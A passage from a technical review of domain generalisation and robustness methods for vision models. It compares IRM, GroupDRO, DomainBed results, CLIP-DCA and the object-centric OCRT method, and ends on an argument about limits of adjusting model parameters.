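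Other methods in this family hold different quantities constant. V-REx penalises the variance of the losses L_d(h) across domains. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. All of them assume that what is constant across the training domains will also be constant in the new one. This assumption can fail when there are few domains, for instance if every training hospital happens to use the same brand of scanner. DANN can also remove information that is useful for diagnosis. If one hospital treats far more cancer patients than the others, signs of cancer also help identify the hospital, so an encoder that removes information about the hospital must remove some of those signs too.

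The second family of methods trains for the worst group. GroupDRO applies distributionally robust optimisation to whole domains, so it minimises the largest L_d(h) instead of the average. If a new domain is a mixture of the old ones, its loss is guaranteed not to exceed the largest of theirs. With losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 at three hospitals, a clinic that draws 50%, 30% and 20% of its patients from their respective populations will have a loss of 0.19, and no mixture can exceed 0.4. The guarantee does not cover a hospital with a new kind of scanner, because its data is not a mixture of data from the other three.

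Augmentation, the third family, changes the training images but keeps the same objective. Training applies a random transformation T to each input, such as a crop, a flip or a change of colour, and minimises the average loss on T(x) with the original label. This assumes that the transformations imitate the difference between the old domains and the new one without changing the correct label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, a model trained on randomly recoloured images can't rely on colour, which helps only if colour was misleading.

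### DomainBed and the strength of plain training

To compare the methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed. Its first version had nine algorithms and seven datasets and involved training 45,900 networks. These are some of the average accuracies on hidden domains, under each way of choosing the settings:

| Method | Held-out examples from training domains | Hiding each training domain | Examples from the hidden domain |
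|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

How the researchers chose the settings made more difference than which method they used. On a set of tinted digits designed much like the colour example above, IRM scored 70.2% against 58.5% for plain training when they chose the settings using examples from the hidden domain. When they used held-out examples from the training domains instead, both methods scored about 52%, barely better than guessing between the two labels.

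Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expanded DomainBed to 14 algorithms and 58,000 models in 2021. No algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. One reason is that many of the methods turn into plain training when their penalty is close to zero, so with careful tuning they can match it but seldom beat it.

Later in 2021, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, by Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, compared 19 methods on six datasets, using more than 85,000 trained models, and found progress over plain training. The progress came mainly from pretraining and augmentation, which DomainBed had given to every method on real images, including its baseline, so this finding does not contradict DomainBed's. The two studies agree that the specialised algorithms add little. In Wiles's study, they were rarely much better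 than ordinary augmentation.

No method in that study was best everywhere. Augmenting the data with a network trained to convert images from one domain to another worked best against misleading correlations, while pretraining worked best when some kinds of example were rare in the training data. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple objects but hurt performance on tissue slides. Results also depended on the task, and when the task was to name a shape's colour instead of the shape itself, every method performed perfectly on values missing from the training data. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody could pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

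### Several shifts at once

In practice, several distribution shifts often occur together. For example, a gender classifier might be trained on photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender and nobody smiles, then tested on photographs in which the correlation is broken and people smile. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, created such combinations from five datasets with labelled attributes and added three real-world datasets of wildlife, satellite and tissue images. They tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data, with more than 100,000 models in all. The table gives average accuracies for methods that all use the same small network, a ResNet-18.

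| Method | Constructed shifts | Real-world sets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no pretraining | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Plain training, pretrained on ImageNet | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Pretraining and AutoAugment | 85.9% | 70.3% |
| Pretraining and GroupDRO | 81.2% | 64.4% |
| Pretraining and IRM | 80.3% | 57.9% |

AutoAugment, which applies combinations of standard image transformations, was not designed for these shifts. A larger plain network, a pretrained vision transformer, did about as well on the real-world datasets (70.9%).

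Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but their effects were not additive. Misleading correlations were the hardest shift, and adding another shift to them hardly lowered accuracy further.

The study also tested seven foundation models zero-shot, including CLIP and GPT-4o. They averaged 82.3% on the constructed shifts but 32.2% on the real-world datasets, for which the study's other models had task-specific training. Changing only the prompt's wording raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 49% to 86% on a dataset of simple shapes. These foundation models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

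### Outside the training environments

The guarantee for worst-group training does not extend beyond the training domains, where error can rise sharply. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict six properties of drug molecules, such as solubility and whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain. Chemists usually test such models on molecules whose core ring structures do not occur in the training data. The researchers made the test harder by holding out the structures that were most remote from the rest and had the fewest neighbours. The median increase in error was 87% compared with an ordinary split of the same size. For entry into the brain, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.41, which is worse than chance.

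They then tried four robust objectives: one in the style of V-REx, one for the worst group, one for the worst-predicted examples, and a penalty of their own. None changed the error by more than about a third of one per cent on average, and every confidence interval included zero. They fixed the strength of each penalty beforehand because tuning it on the remote molecules would have leaked test data. A stronger penalty might therefore have had a larger effect.

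Replacing the simple network with one that takes the molecule as a graph raised the AUC for predicting entry into the brain from 0.41 to 0.66. These are small specialised models, not foundation models, but the result fits the theory, because an objective that balances the training environments uses no information about other environments.

### When the hidden domain is not hidden

Holding out a domain is a weak test of generalisation if the model has already trained on data from that domain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls domain generalisation benchmarks contradictory even without foundation models, because researchers look at the "unseen" domain every time they test a new idea on it. Pretraining makes the problem worse because the pretraining data may already include that domain.

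*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet with labels, training only a linear classifier on their features beat full fine-tuning on unseen test domains. This advantage vanished when the pretraining used images without their labels, which the paper takes as evidence that labelled pretraining leaks information about the test domains. It recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, but concedes that models trained from scratch can be far from what people use.

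Leakage of test domains into the training data is larger for CLIP and harder to remove. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to retrain CLIP without drawings to show how much of its performance on drawings came from having seen them in training. Few groups can repeat that for every domain they want to test.

### Ranking the datasets and making CLIP forget

To find a less resource-intensive test, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet alone and tested it on 33 datasets, including digits, wildlife, flowers, cars, satellite images and tissue slides. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts this single-source setting as domain generalisation too.

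Each dataset's out-of-distribution score relative to ImageNet was the average of an image part and a text part. The image part estimates how far the dataset's images are from ImageNet's. The text part is the total probability CLIP gives to the dataset's own class names when choosing among those and ImageNet's. The combined score had a correlation of −0.756 with the change in accuracy that fine-tuning caused, so the further a dataset was from ImageNet, the more fine-tuning tended to hurt. Accuracy on flower species fell from 60.1% to 30.8%, and on car models from 52.2% to 20.0%.

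The score is less convincing as a measure of unfamiliar images. Its image part alone had a correlation of only −0.099, compared with −0.608 for the text part, and its scores were 0.8 out of 100 for tissue slides but 51.6 for ImageNet's own test photographs. The ranking probably reflects unfamiliar classes more than unfamiliar kinds of picture.

In the second test, Son and colleagues made CLIP forget DomainNet's images. They attached a small classifier to the image encoder to distinguish these images from random noise, and trained the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, they trained CLIP on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its general abilities. As a control, they trained another copy on the captioned images alone.

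| Test data | Original CLIP | Captions only | Captions and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| Average of the 33 datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

DomainNet is not one of the 33 datasets, so the unlearning affected more than its target. The average loss was 5.6 points, but the control also lost 1.4 points, so unlearning accounts for 4.2 points of the loss.

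The DomainNet scores show that the forgetting was incomplete. Some of the knowledge may also have been suppressed rather than erased, since accuracy on PACS sketches dropped from 83.3% to 30.0% with unlearning, then rose to 71.1% after plain fine-tuning on ImageNet's photographs. The unlearned model is therefore a useful but imperfect stand-in for a CLIP that never saw drawings.

Methods that stay close to the pretrained weights should struggle if those weights no longer suit the new domain, so this setting is also a harder test for them. Starting from the unlearned model, WiSE-FT beat plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-Sketch (40.0% against 34.7%) but lost to it on ImageNet-R (43.0% against 52.6%) and ImageNet-A (9.4% against 15.0%). These results partly support that expectation, though the comparison is not quite fair because WiSE-FT used a linear classifier here and plain fine-tuning used the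 texts of the class names.

### Why forced invariance hurts, and CLIP-DCA

DANN, a domain generalisation method, removes all signs of the domain from the encoder's features. With CLIP, it performed slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Son and colleagues explain that removing these signs forces the encoder to discard much of what it learned from the web about styles and textures, some of which helps to tell classes apart in other domains. Zhao warned of the same risk in an analysis of distribution shift.

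CLIP-DCA instead lets the encoder represent the domain but is designed to keep that information out of the final classification. It needs examples of many styles, which ImageNet lacks. LLaVA therefore generated a list of 512 styles, such as "pixel art", and an image generator made eight pictures in each from prompts that named no class. LLaVA then generated a text description of each style.

CLIP normally ends in one projection that turns the encoder's features into an embedding. CLIP-DCA keeps it as the "class head" and adds a second projection, the "domain head". Training combines six losses:

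- On ImageNet's images, one loss matches the class head's output to the text of the correct class name, and another makes it uncorrelated with the domain head's output.
- On the generated images, one loss matches the domain head's output to the description of the style, and another aligns the text encoder with LLaVA's internal representation of that style.
- Also on the generated images, two losses make the class head's output uncorrelated with the domain head's output and with the style description.

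The program standardises both outputs over a batch of images, computes the correlation c_k between their k-th coordinates, and uses Σ c_k² as the loss. Even a loss of zero does not guarantee the intended independence, because the first coordinate of one output can still depend on the second coordinate of the other. After training, the developer discards the domain head and uses CLIP as usual.

The fairest results start from the unlearned CLIP and give every method the same additional data. These are averages over the 33 datasets:

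| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet only | ImageNet and the captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6% | 52.1% |

Without fine-tuning, the unlearned model scored 45.5%. CLIP-DCA gained 5.0 points over plain fine-tuning in the first column and 3.1 in the second. Adding the captioned images to plain fine-tuning gained 5.4 points, so more varied data helped as much as the new method.

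The losses that separate class from domain seem to matter most. With the captioned images, training the domain head without these losses gave an average of 49.1%, no real improvement on 49.0%. Adding the losses raised the average to 50.8%, and using LLaVA's representations as well gave the full 52.1%.

Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the settings. They compared loss weights by average accuracy on the same 33 datasets, a kind of selection that DomainBed treats as cheating, but used published defaults for the competing methods' special settings. Average accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 52.1% across the weights they tried, so the worst did no better than plain fine-tuning.

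CLIP-DCA reduced the damage from fine-tuning on the most remote datasets but did not always remove it. Starting from the original CLIP, it scored 53.2% on flowers and 40.6% on cars, about 20 points above plain fine-tuning on each but still below CLIP without fine-tuning. Methods that change only a few parameters did best on such datasets.

### Four axes of universality

Whether CLIP-DCA counts as a universal method depends on what has to vary. Four things can:

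- The task, such as classifying images, outlining objects or answering questions.
- The kind of shift, such as a new style, a new place or a broken correlation.
- The threat model, such as tiny pixel changes or poisoned training data.
- The architecture of the model.

Let G be a method's gain over plain training with the same model and data. A method is universal over a stated range of tasks, shifts, threat models and architectures if G is positive for every combination in that range, with one rule for choosing the settings. The range has to be explicit because nobody can list the whole open world. An average gain is not enough, since it can hide a loss on one combination. Nor is success along each axis separately. Five tasks, five shifts, three threat models and four architectures make 300 combinations, and most papers test a handful. (The quality of the labels can vary within any of these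 combinations. In Wiles's study, the ranking of methods stayed fairly stable as the labels became noisier.)

The table places some of the methods on the four axes according to both where they can run and where they help. These can differ, as with IRM, which can run on almost any classifier with labelled domains but rarely helps.

| Method | Tasks | Kinds of shift | Threat models | Architectures |
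|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, DANN, V-REx | Any with several labelled domains | Small and inconsistent gains | Not designed for attacks | Runs on most; gains can reverse |
| GroupDRO | Any with labelled groups | Guarantee only for mixtures of the groups | Not designed for attacks | Runs on most |
| Augmentation | Mainly images; other data need other transformations | Broad gains if the transformations fit | Not designed for attacks | Runs on most |
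| CLIP-DCA | Image classification | Average gain over 33 datasets | Untested | Needs paired image and text encoders |
| WiSE-FT | Any with a pretrained and a fine-tuned model | Gains on many natural shifts, with exceptions | Hardly any gain | Runs on most |
| FARE | Systems built on an image encoder | Can lower accuracy | Tiny pixel changes | Needs an encoder and a frozen copy |

A method that beats plain training on one architecture can lose to it on another. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* trained models on clean and slightly noisy digits, then tested them with more noise. At one noise level, V-REx scored 90.1% against plain training's 77.8% on a small network, but 64.6% against 97.4% on a ResNet-50. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, beat plain training on both networks. Its lead was larger at a higher noise level, where it scored 35.7% against 26.5%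 on the small network and 76.5% against 54.8% on the ResNet-50.

### How specific existing methods are

The case for OCRT rests partly on the premise that most existing methods fit only one task or one model. Methods built around CLIP or SAM can largely run only on the task or model they were designed for. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts such methods by whether they change the text prompts, the parameters or the features. A method that learns better text prompts, for example, cannot be used with the original SAM, which has no text prompts to improve.

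Methods that change parameters are easier to apply in new settings, and weight interpolation is the clearest example. One such method, WiSE-FT, needs only two sets of weights for the same network, so it works without masks, class names or labelled domains. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that WiSE-FT raised CLIP's average accuracy from 82.4% to 86.3% on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, and from 56.2% to 60.8% on DomainNet. However, accuracy on DomainNet's photographs fell from 82.9% to 81.7%.

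Jeon and colleagues found that methods that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others, even when designed for only one. This is compatible with the finding that the best method varies, because a method can be useful in many settings without being the best in any of them. Pretraining and augmentation are the best examples of broadly useful methods, and both are older and simpler than most of the methods meant to replace them.

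Some researchers think that a single model for all domains is the wrong goal. The same paper on prompt guidance proposes learning a text prompt for each training domain to serve as a small expert, then weighting the experts separately for each new image. Its theorem gives conditions under which the upper bound on the experts' error is smaller than the bound for one model fine-tuned on all the training domains, but a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The theorem also assumes that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains, so, like GroupDRO's guarantee, it does not cover domains outside such mixtures.

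Few studies test whether these methods work across threat models. DomainBed and the studies by Wiles and Jeon together trained more than 240,000 models, but none of their tests included an attacker. Weight interpolation, the most widely applicable of these remedies, barely improved CLIP's accuracy under attack. The premise that existing methods are specific rather than universal is therefore too strong for natural shifts, where a few simple remedies help widely. It is much closer to the truth for any method that has to withstand both shifts and attacks.

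## Two proposals for a universal remedy: structured representations and agents

Two recent papers propose different remedies for the full range of problems that models face in the open world. Tang and colleagues change the model itself with OCRT, a method that makes a vision model represent an image as a set of objects and relations. Wang and colleagues, whose stage-by-stage definition of out-of-distribution inputs was discussed earlier, argue that no change to a model can be enough. They want developers to build a system around the model that can consult documents, use tools and check answers.

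### Why objects and relations

The case for OCRT starts from human vision. Tang and colleagues think people cope so well with unfamiliar places because they separate a scene into objects and work out how those objects relate. In their view, SAM and CLIP process a dense grid of image features without dividing it into objects, and have no explicit way to relate one object to another. Low-level factors such as background and lighting can therefore cause errors.

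The formal version assumes that the mix of objects differs between training and use, while the process that turns objects into an image stays the same. This assumption fits new arrangements of familiar objects. It fits a new hospital scanner or an attack on pixel values less well, because neither changes the objects, and the scanner does change the process.

### Dividing an image into slots

To find objects, OCRT uses slot attention, a technique that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. A slot is a list of numbers that can come to describe any one region of the image. The program starts with K random slots and the encoder's features for N image patches, then refines the slots in rounds:

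1. It computes a score M_ij for how well patch i matches slot j.
2. It converts each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il).
3. For each slot, it averages the features of all the patches, weighted by the slot's shares.
4. A small recurrent network updates the slot from this average, and the next round begins.

The second step makes the slots compete. Suppose a patch has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three slots. Their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first slot's score then rises to 4, its share rises to 94%, and the other two lose most of the patch although their own scores haven't changed. After a few rounds, each slot tends to settle on a group of similar patches. (The formula printed in the OCRT paper exchanges the upper limits of two sums, apparently by mistake.)

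The groups need not be objects, so the slots also need a training signal. A decoder turns each slot k into a guess ẑ_k at the features of every patch and a mask m_k, which gives the slot's share of each patch. The masks add up to 1 at every patch. OCRT combines the guesses and compares the result with the encoder's real features z:

ẑ = Σ_k m_k ⊙ ẑ_k, with the loss ‖ẑ − z‖²,

where ⊙ means multiplication patch by patch. A few slots hold much less information than hundreds of patches. The cheapest way to keep the loss low is to give each slot a region that a short description can cover, and an object is often such a region. This takes no labels.

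It works very well on simple rendered scenes. Locatello and colleagues scored 98.8% for agreement with the true objects in scenes of up to six plain shapes. Photographs are harder, partly because the right way to divide them into objects depends on the task. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) gives the example of a tree, whose branches and leaves could each be separate objects or all be parts of one.

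### From slots to relation tokens

OCRT calls the features inside a slot's mask a concept, c_k, and scores its importance by its average cosine similarity to all K concepts, itself included:

ω_k = (1/K) Σ_j cos(c_k, c_j).

In the experiments on SAM, OCRT uses eight concepts (K = 8) and keeps the seven with the highest scores. It then multiplies each patch's features by the sum of the seven remaining masks, so the features of a patch that belonged 90% to the discarded concept shrink to a tenth of their original values.

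This is an odd measure of importance, because it ignores the task and favours concepts that resemble the others. Suppose an image contains three concepts: two stretches of gut wall and a polyp. If the similarity is 0.9 between the two stretches of wall and 0.2 between the polyp and each of them, each wall concept scores (1 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.70 and the polyp scores (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.47. OCRT would discard the polyp. This may happen rarely, since OCRT discards only one of eight slots, and Tang and colleagues report that the filter helps on their benchmarks.

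The remaining step connects the concepts in a graph. A node's degree, its number of connections, is proportional to its importance, so a concept with a score of 0.8 gets twice as many connections as one with 0.4. Each layer of the graph replaces the features of a node o with a weighted average of its neighbours' features:

z_o ← (1/C) Σ exp(sim(o′, o)) z_o′,

where the sum runs over the neighbours o′, sim measures similarity and C is a normalising constant. A neighbour with a similarity of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a similarity of 0. Some neighbours come from nearby and others from the whole image. After the last layer, OCRT projects the result into a few "relation tokens", lists of numbers in a form that the foundation model can process alongside its own.

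Tang and colleagues call this high-order relational reasoning, which somewhat overstates what it does. The average passes information between regions, but nothing in the formula represents relations such as "behind" or "part of", so the model would have to learn them by itself.

The paper's supplement compares this graph with simpler ones. On polyps with polygon prompts, OCRT scored 89.9%. Connecting every node to every other gave 88.1%, and connecting each node to its nearest neighbours gave 87.7%. WeSAM, the earlier method on which OCRT builds, scored 67.4%. The rule that ties degree to importance accounts for about two points of OCRT's 22.5-point lead over WeSAM. In a few other tests, such as skin lesions with point prompts, the fully connected graph did slightly better (67.8% against 66.9%).

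### Two models, two training procedures

For SAM, OCRT first trains the slots for 400 passes through the new images, then trains the graph and the adapted model for 50 more. The loss in the second stage compares the model's mask with the mask from an anchor copy of the model, as in WeSAM. Unlike WeSAM, which keeps the anchor frozen, OCRT copies the new weights into the anchor after every pass that improves the results on a validation set. The anchor can then improve during training, and the validation check guards against confirmation bias. However, if the check measures improvement in mIoU, it requires true masks, so strong labels indirectly steer the training.

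For CLIP, OCRT uses the loss from FARE, which pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the original embedding of the clean one. OCRT only adds the relation tokens to the image encoder's usual input tokens. It trains on the same data as FARE, for the same number of passes.

### The scores on SAM

Tang and colleagues tested SAM on seven datasets with three kinds of prompt. These are some of the results, as mIoU in percent:

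| Images and prompt | SAM | WeSAM, rerun | OCRT | SAM fine-tuned on true masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO), box | 74.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO), polygon | 65.6 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| Polyps (Kvasir-SEG), points | 62.3 | 75.2 | 84.7 | 77.5 |
| Polyps (Kvasir-SEG), polygon | 54.0 | 67.4 | 89.9 | 81.6 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), points | 53.4 | 62.1 | 66.9 | 79.8 |
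| Camouflaged objects (COD10K), polygon | 40.0 | 45.9 | 51.5 | 64.9 |

OCRT beat the WeSAM figures in all 21 combinations. Those figures match the ones Zhang and colleagues published for WeSAM on six of the datasets, but the rerun scores on COCO were lower. Compared with the original COCO scores, OCRT is 1.4 percentage points lower with box prompts (78.7% against 80.1%), but 1.7 higher with point prompts and 3.3 higher with polygons.

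In ten of the 21 combinations, OCRT also beat SAM fine-tuned on true masks, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an upper bound. This is possible because the bound applies only to plain SAM, while OCRT has about a fifth more parameters and an extra path that carries fine detail from an early layer to the mask decoder. A fairer comparison would give plain SAM the same extra path and train it on true masks. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from representing objects and relations and how much from the added parameters and fine detail.

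The biggest gains may come simply from learning to follow the polygon prompt, which already traces the object's outline but which SAM used poorly. A model that learned only this would score far higher without representing the scene any better. On polyps, OCRT scores almost the same with polygons (89.9%) as with boxes (90.0%), which is consistent with this explanation.

With its extra components, OCRT needs 782 billion operations, compared with 521 billion for WeSAM, and inference takes 0.08 seconds instead of 0.06, according to the supplement.

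### The scores on CLIP

On CLIP the gains are much smaller. Tang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 63.2% on clean images, against 61.1% for FARE, and 33.4% against 32.4% under attack at 4/255. These averages don't cover the same datasets. OCRT's include ImageNet, on which both methods trained, and FARE's leave it out. Here are the averages over the 13 datasets that remain without ImageNet:

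| | FARE | OCRT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 62.3% | 1.2 points |
| Attacked at 4/255, trained at 4/255 | 32.4% | 33.2% | 0.7 points |
| Attacked at 2/255, trained at 2/255 | 43.1% | 45.1% | 2.1 points |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded averages.) OCRT scored higher than FARE on all 13 datasets in all three rows, so the small improvement is probably real. It also carried over to LLaVA, whose CIDEr score for captions under attack at 4/255 was 42.4 with OCRT's encoder and 40.9 with FARE's.

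OCRT may be less robust than its scores suggest. Tang and colleagues tested it with the procedure that Schlarmann and colleagues had used for FARE, a plain encoder. OCRT adds a hard cut between the concepts it keeps and the one it drops, and slots that start from random values. Both additions can make gradients less useful to an attacker, which made some earlier defences look stronger than they were. An attack that averages over many random starting values for the slots would be a better test.

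### How universal OCRT is

The paper presents OCRT as a general scheme that works across tasks and models. The design carries over from SAM to CLIP, but OCRT trains the slots and graph again for each model, and for SAM it trains them on images from the new domain. It also takes its loss from a specialised method in each case, WeSAM for SAM and FARE for CLIP, so it is best described as an addition to those methods.

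The tests of OCRT also omit most combinations of model and failure, including attacks on SAM and weak supervision of CLIP. On natural shifts, OCRT recovered only part of the accuracy that CLIP lost to adversarial fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions, the original CLIP scored 87.9%, FARE 80.2% and OCRT 83.5%. On satellite images the scores were 62.6%, 18.3% and 19.3%. A developer concerned about shift but not attacks would do better to use the original CLIP. The image encoders of SAM and CLIP are also both transformers, so the results do not show how OCRT would work with another architecture.

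In the supplement, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of slots has "a significant impact on performance", although the main paper describes OCRT as insensitive to its settings. They compared the regions covered by 2, 4, 8 and 16 slots. In everyday photographs, more slots divided a train into its carriages, which is harmless. In medical images with a single object, many slots competed for trivial patches and began to follow texture instead of meaning. Camouflaged scenes needed more slots. With eight, the regions tended to depend on fixed positions in the image, while 16 could pick out the hidden animal. The best number for one kind of image is therefore a bad choice for another, and in the open world the kind of image isn't known in advance.

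Slot attention researchers have worked on this for some time. *MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove the fixed number of slots, and *QASA* (2026) chooses which slots to keep for each image based on their quality. *QASA* reports that earlier adaptive methods favoured prominent objects over fine structures and performed worse than methods with a fixed number of slots, which its own method outperforms on complex scenes. OCRT could presumably adopt such a method, but would then need new tests.

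### Do pretrained models lack objects?

No one appears to have independently replicated OCRT, so the best outside evidence is about its components. Some of that evidence contradicts the premise that foundation models cannot divide a scene into objects.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, compared slots with segmentation models on MOVi-E, a set of rendered scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects each. They measured how well the best-fitting mask overlapped each object. SAM scored 69.7% and the best slot method scored 29.9%, so there is little reason to use slots to teach SAM where the objects are.

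SAM might still draw good outlines without representing objects in its internal features. *Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) examined this question for DINOv2, another vision model, which learned from images without labels. A simple classifier was trained to tell from the features of two patches whether both belong to the same object. It was right 71% of the time for large objects and about 79% for medium and small ones. The strongest slot method, working from the same kind of features, scored 75% for large objects, 77% for medium and 70% for small. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled masks, which the slot method did not have. But its success still shows that DINOv2's ordinary features contain information about objects.

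Dev and colleagues then connected either patch features or slots to several language models and tested the combinations on questions about images. With the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, patch features scored 86.8% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image, and the best slots scored 82.6%. On a test of locating the object that a phrase describes, patch features scored 67.4% and slots 45.1%. Adding more slots hardly helped; going from 7 to 144 raised one method's POPE score from 82.3% to 83.2%.

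Slots can lose information because they compress hundreds of patches into a few vectors, and because the slot encoder may distort what it keeps. One experiment separated these effects by keeping one slot method's masks but replacing each slot with the plain average of DINOv2's features inside its mask. A simple classifier named the object correctly 61% of the time from the averages and 49% of the time from the slots. For an older slot method, there was no difference. When all the features were plain averages, the method with better masks led to better answers, so a good division into objects has some value.

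These experiments replaced the patch features with slots, whereas OCRT keeps CLIP's own tokens and adds to them. Loss of information is therefore a smaller risk for OCRT than for the methods that Dev and colleagues tested. But the results weaken OCRT's premise, because some of the structure it is meant to supply is already present.

### When slots do help

The best evidence in favour of slots concerns unfamiliar combinations. Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, built rendered worlds in which they controlled every object. In one of them, an object is a combination of shape, size and material, with 192 possibilities. They held back 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest. A transformer then answered questions about each image, using either DINOv2's 256 patch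 features or seven slots computed from them. These are the accuracies on the unseen combinations:

| Variety of training objects | Small transformer, patches | Small transformer, slots | Larger transformer, patches | Larger transformer, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Low | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots clearly help the small transformer. The larger one gains little from them and does better with patches when the training objects are varied. In the other two rendered worlds, the differences are smaller. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better when data, variety or computing power is limited. This is compatible with the poor results for slots in language models, which had plenty of all three and could use the detail that slots leave out. It also suggests that OCRT's approach has the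 best chance when adapting a model with a few hundred medical images.

Evidence on robustness to shift is less favourable. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) found that one unusual object in a scene had little harmful effect on how a slot model handled the others. But *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a thesis that includes the same study, adds that robustness varied widely when a shift altered the image in a less structured way. Adversarial noise is among the least structured changes that can be made to an image.

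Some of the robustness credited to slots may come from the pretrained features beneath them. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tested models that plan actions in simulated environments after the objects' appearance changed. A model that planned with slots did best, and one that planned with DINO's patch features lost only a little performance, while a third, trained from scratch without pretrained features, collapsed. All three failed when an object's shape changed, which also changed how it moved on contact. In robotics, *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) cites a large comparison in which slots improved a robot's handling of objects under new lighting, textures and clutter. The other methods in that comparison also used frozen encoders, so slots may add something for a robot that has to act on particular objects.

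### Choosing the right object

Dividing a scene is only useful if the model then attends to the right part. Rubinstein and colleagues tested the two steps separately with OCCAM, a procedure that needs no training. A segmentation model outlines everything in the image. OCCAM then places each object on a plain grey background, crops it and classifies it with CLIP. One version chooses which object's label to report by how certain five CLIP models are about each object. Another picks the object for which CLIP gives the true label the highest probability. This requires knowing the true label, so it is impossible in practice, but it shows how good the choice could be.

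| Test with misleading surroundings | CLIP on the whole image | Choice by certainty | Choice by true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars (worst group) | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

Isolating the object removes most of the harm from a misleading background, as long as the right object is chosen. With a realistic selection method, the gain on Waterbirds falls from 12 points to 3, and on ImageNet-9 it becomes a loss. OCRT has the same problem when it selects which concept to suppress, and average similarity is hardly more reliable than certainty for making that choice.

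Representing images with objects and concepts doesn't require slots either. *Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) gets objects from a detector or from SAM and classifies images by the concepts found in each object. It beat a similar method that uses only image-level concepts, most clearly on a task that requires reasoning about which objects are present.

### The coverage ceiling

OCRT is an example of what Wang and colleagues call model-centrism, the assumption that one should respond to a distribution shift by adjusting the model. They apply the term to robust training and augmentation, which adjust the model before use, and to methods such as Tent, which adjust it during use. Their central claim is that for some inputs, no such adjustment will work.

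Let Θ be the set of all parameter settings that a developer could practically reach from the current ones, and let ε be the highest error the developer can tolerate. An input x is reachable if some setting in Θ gives an expected loss of at most ε on it. Wang and colleagues call the limit of the set of reachable inputs the parameter coverage ceiling, and argue that two kinds of input are always beyond it.

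The argument about missing facts has three premises:

1. Some questions require a fact that the model's parameters do not contain, such as the outcome of yesterday's election or a figure in a private document.
2. Changing the parameters can add only information that was in the data behind the change.
3. During use, that data consists of unlabelled inputs and signals computed from them, which do not contain the fact.

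If all three hold, no adjustment makes the question answerable. The second is hard to dispute. The third is true of Tent, which learns only from the images it has to classify, but false for a developer who can fine-tune the model on yesterday's news or on the private document. A retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant ones, needs the same texts, so the argument compares an agent that has the documents with a model that doesn't.

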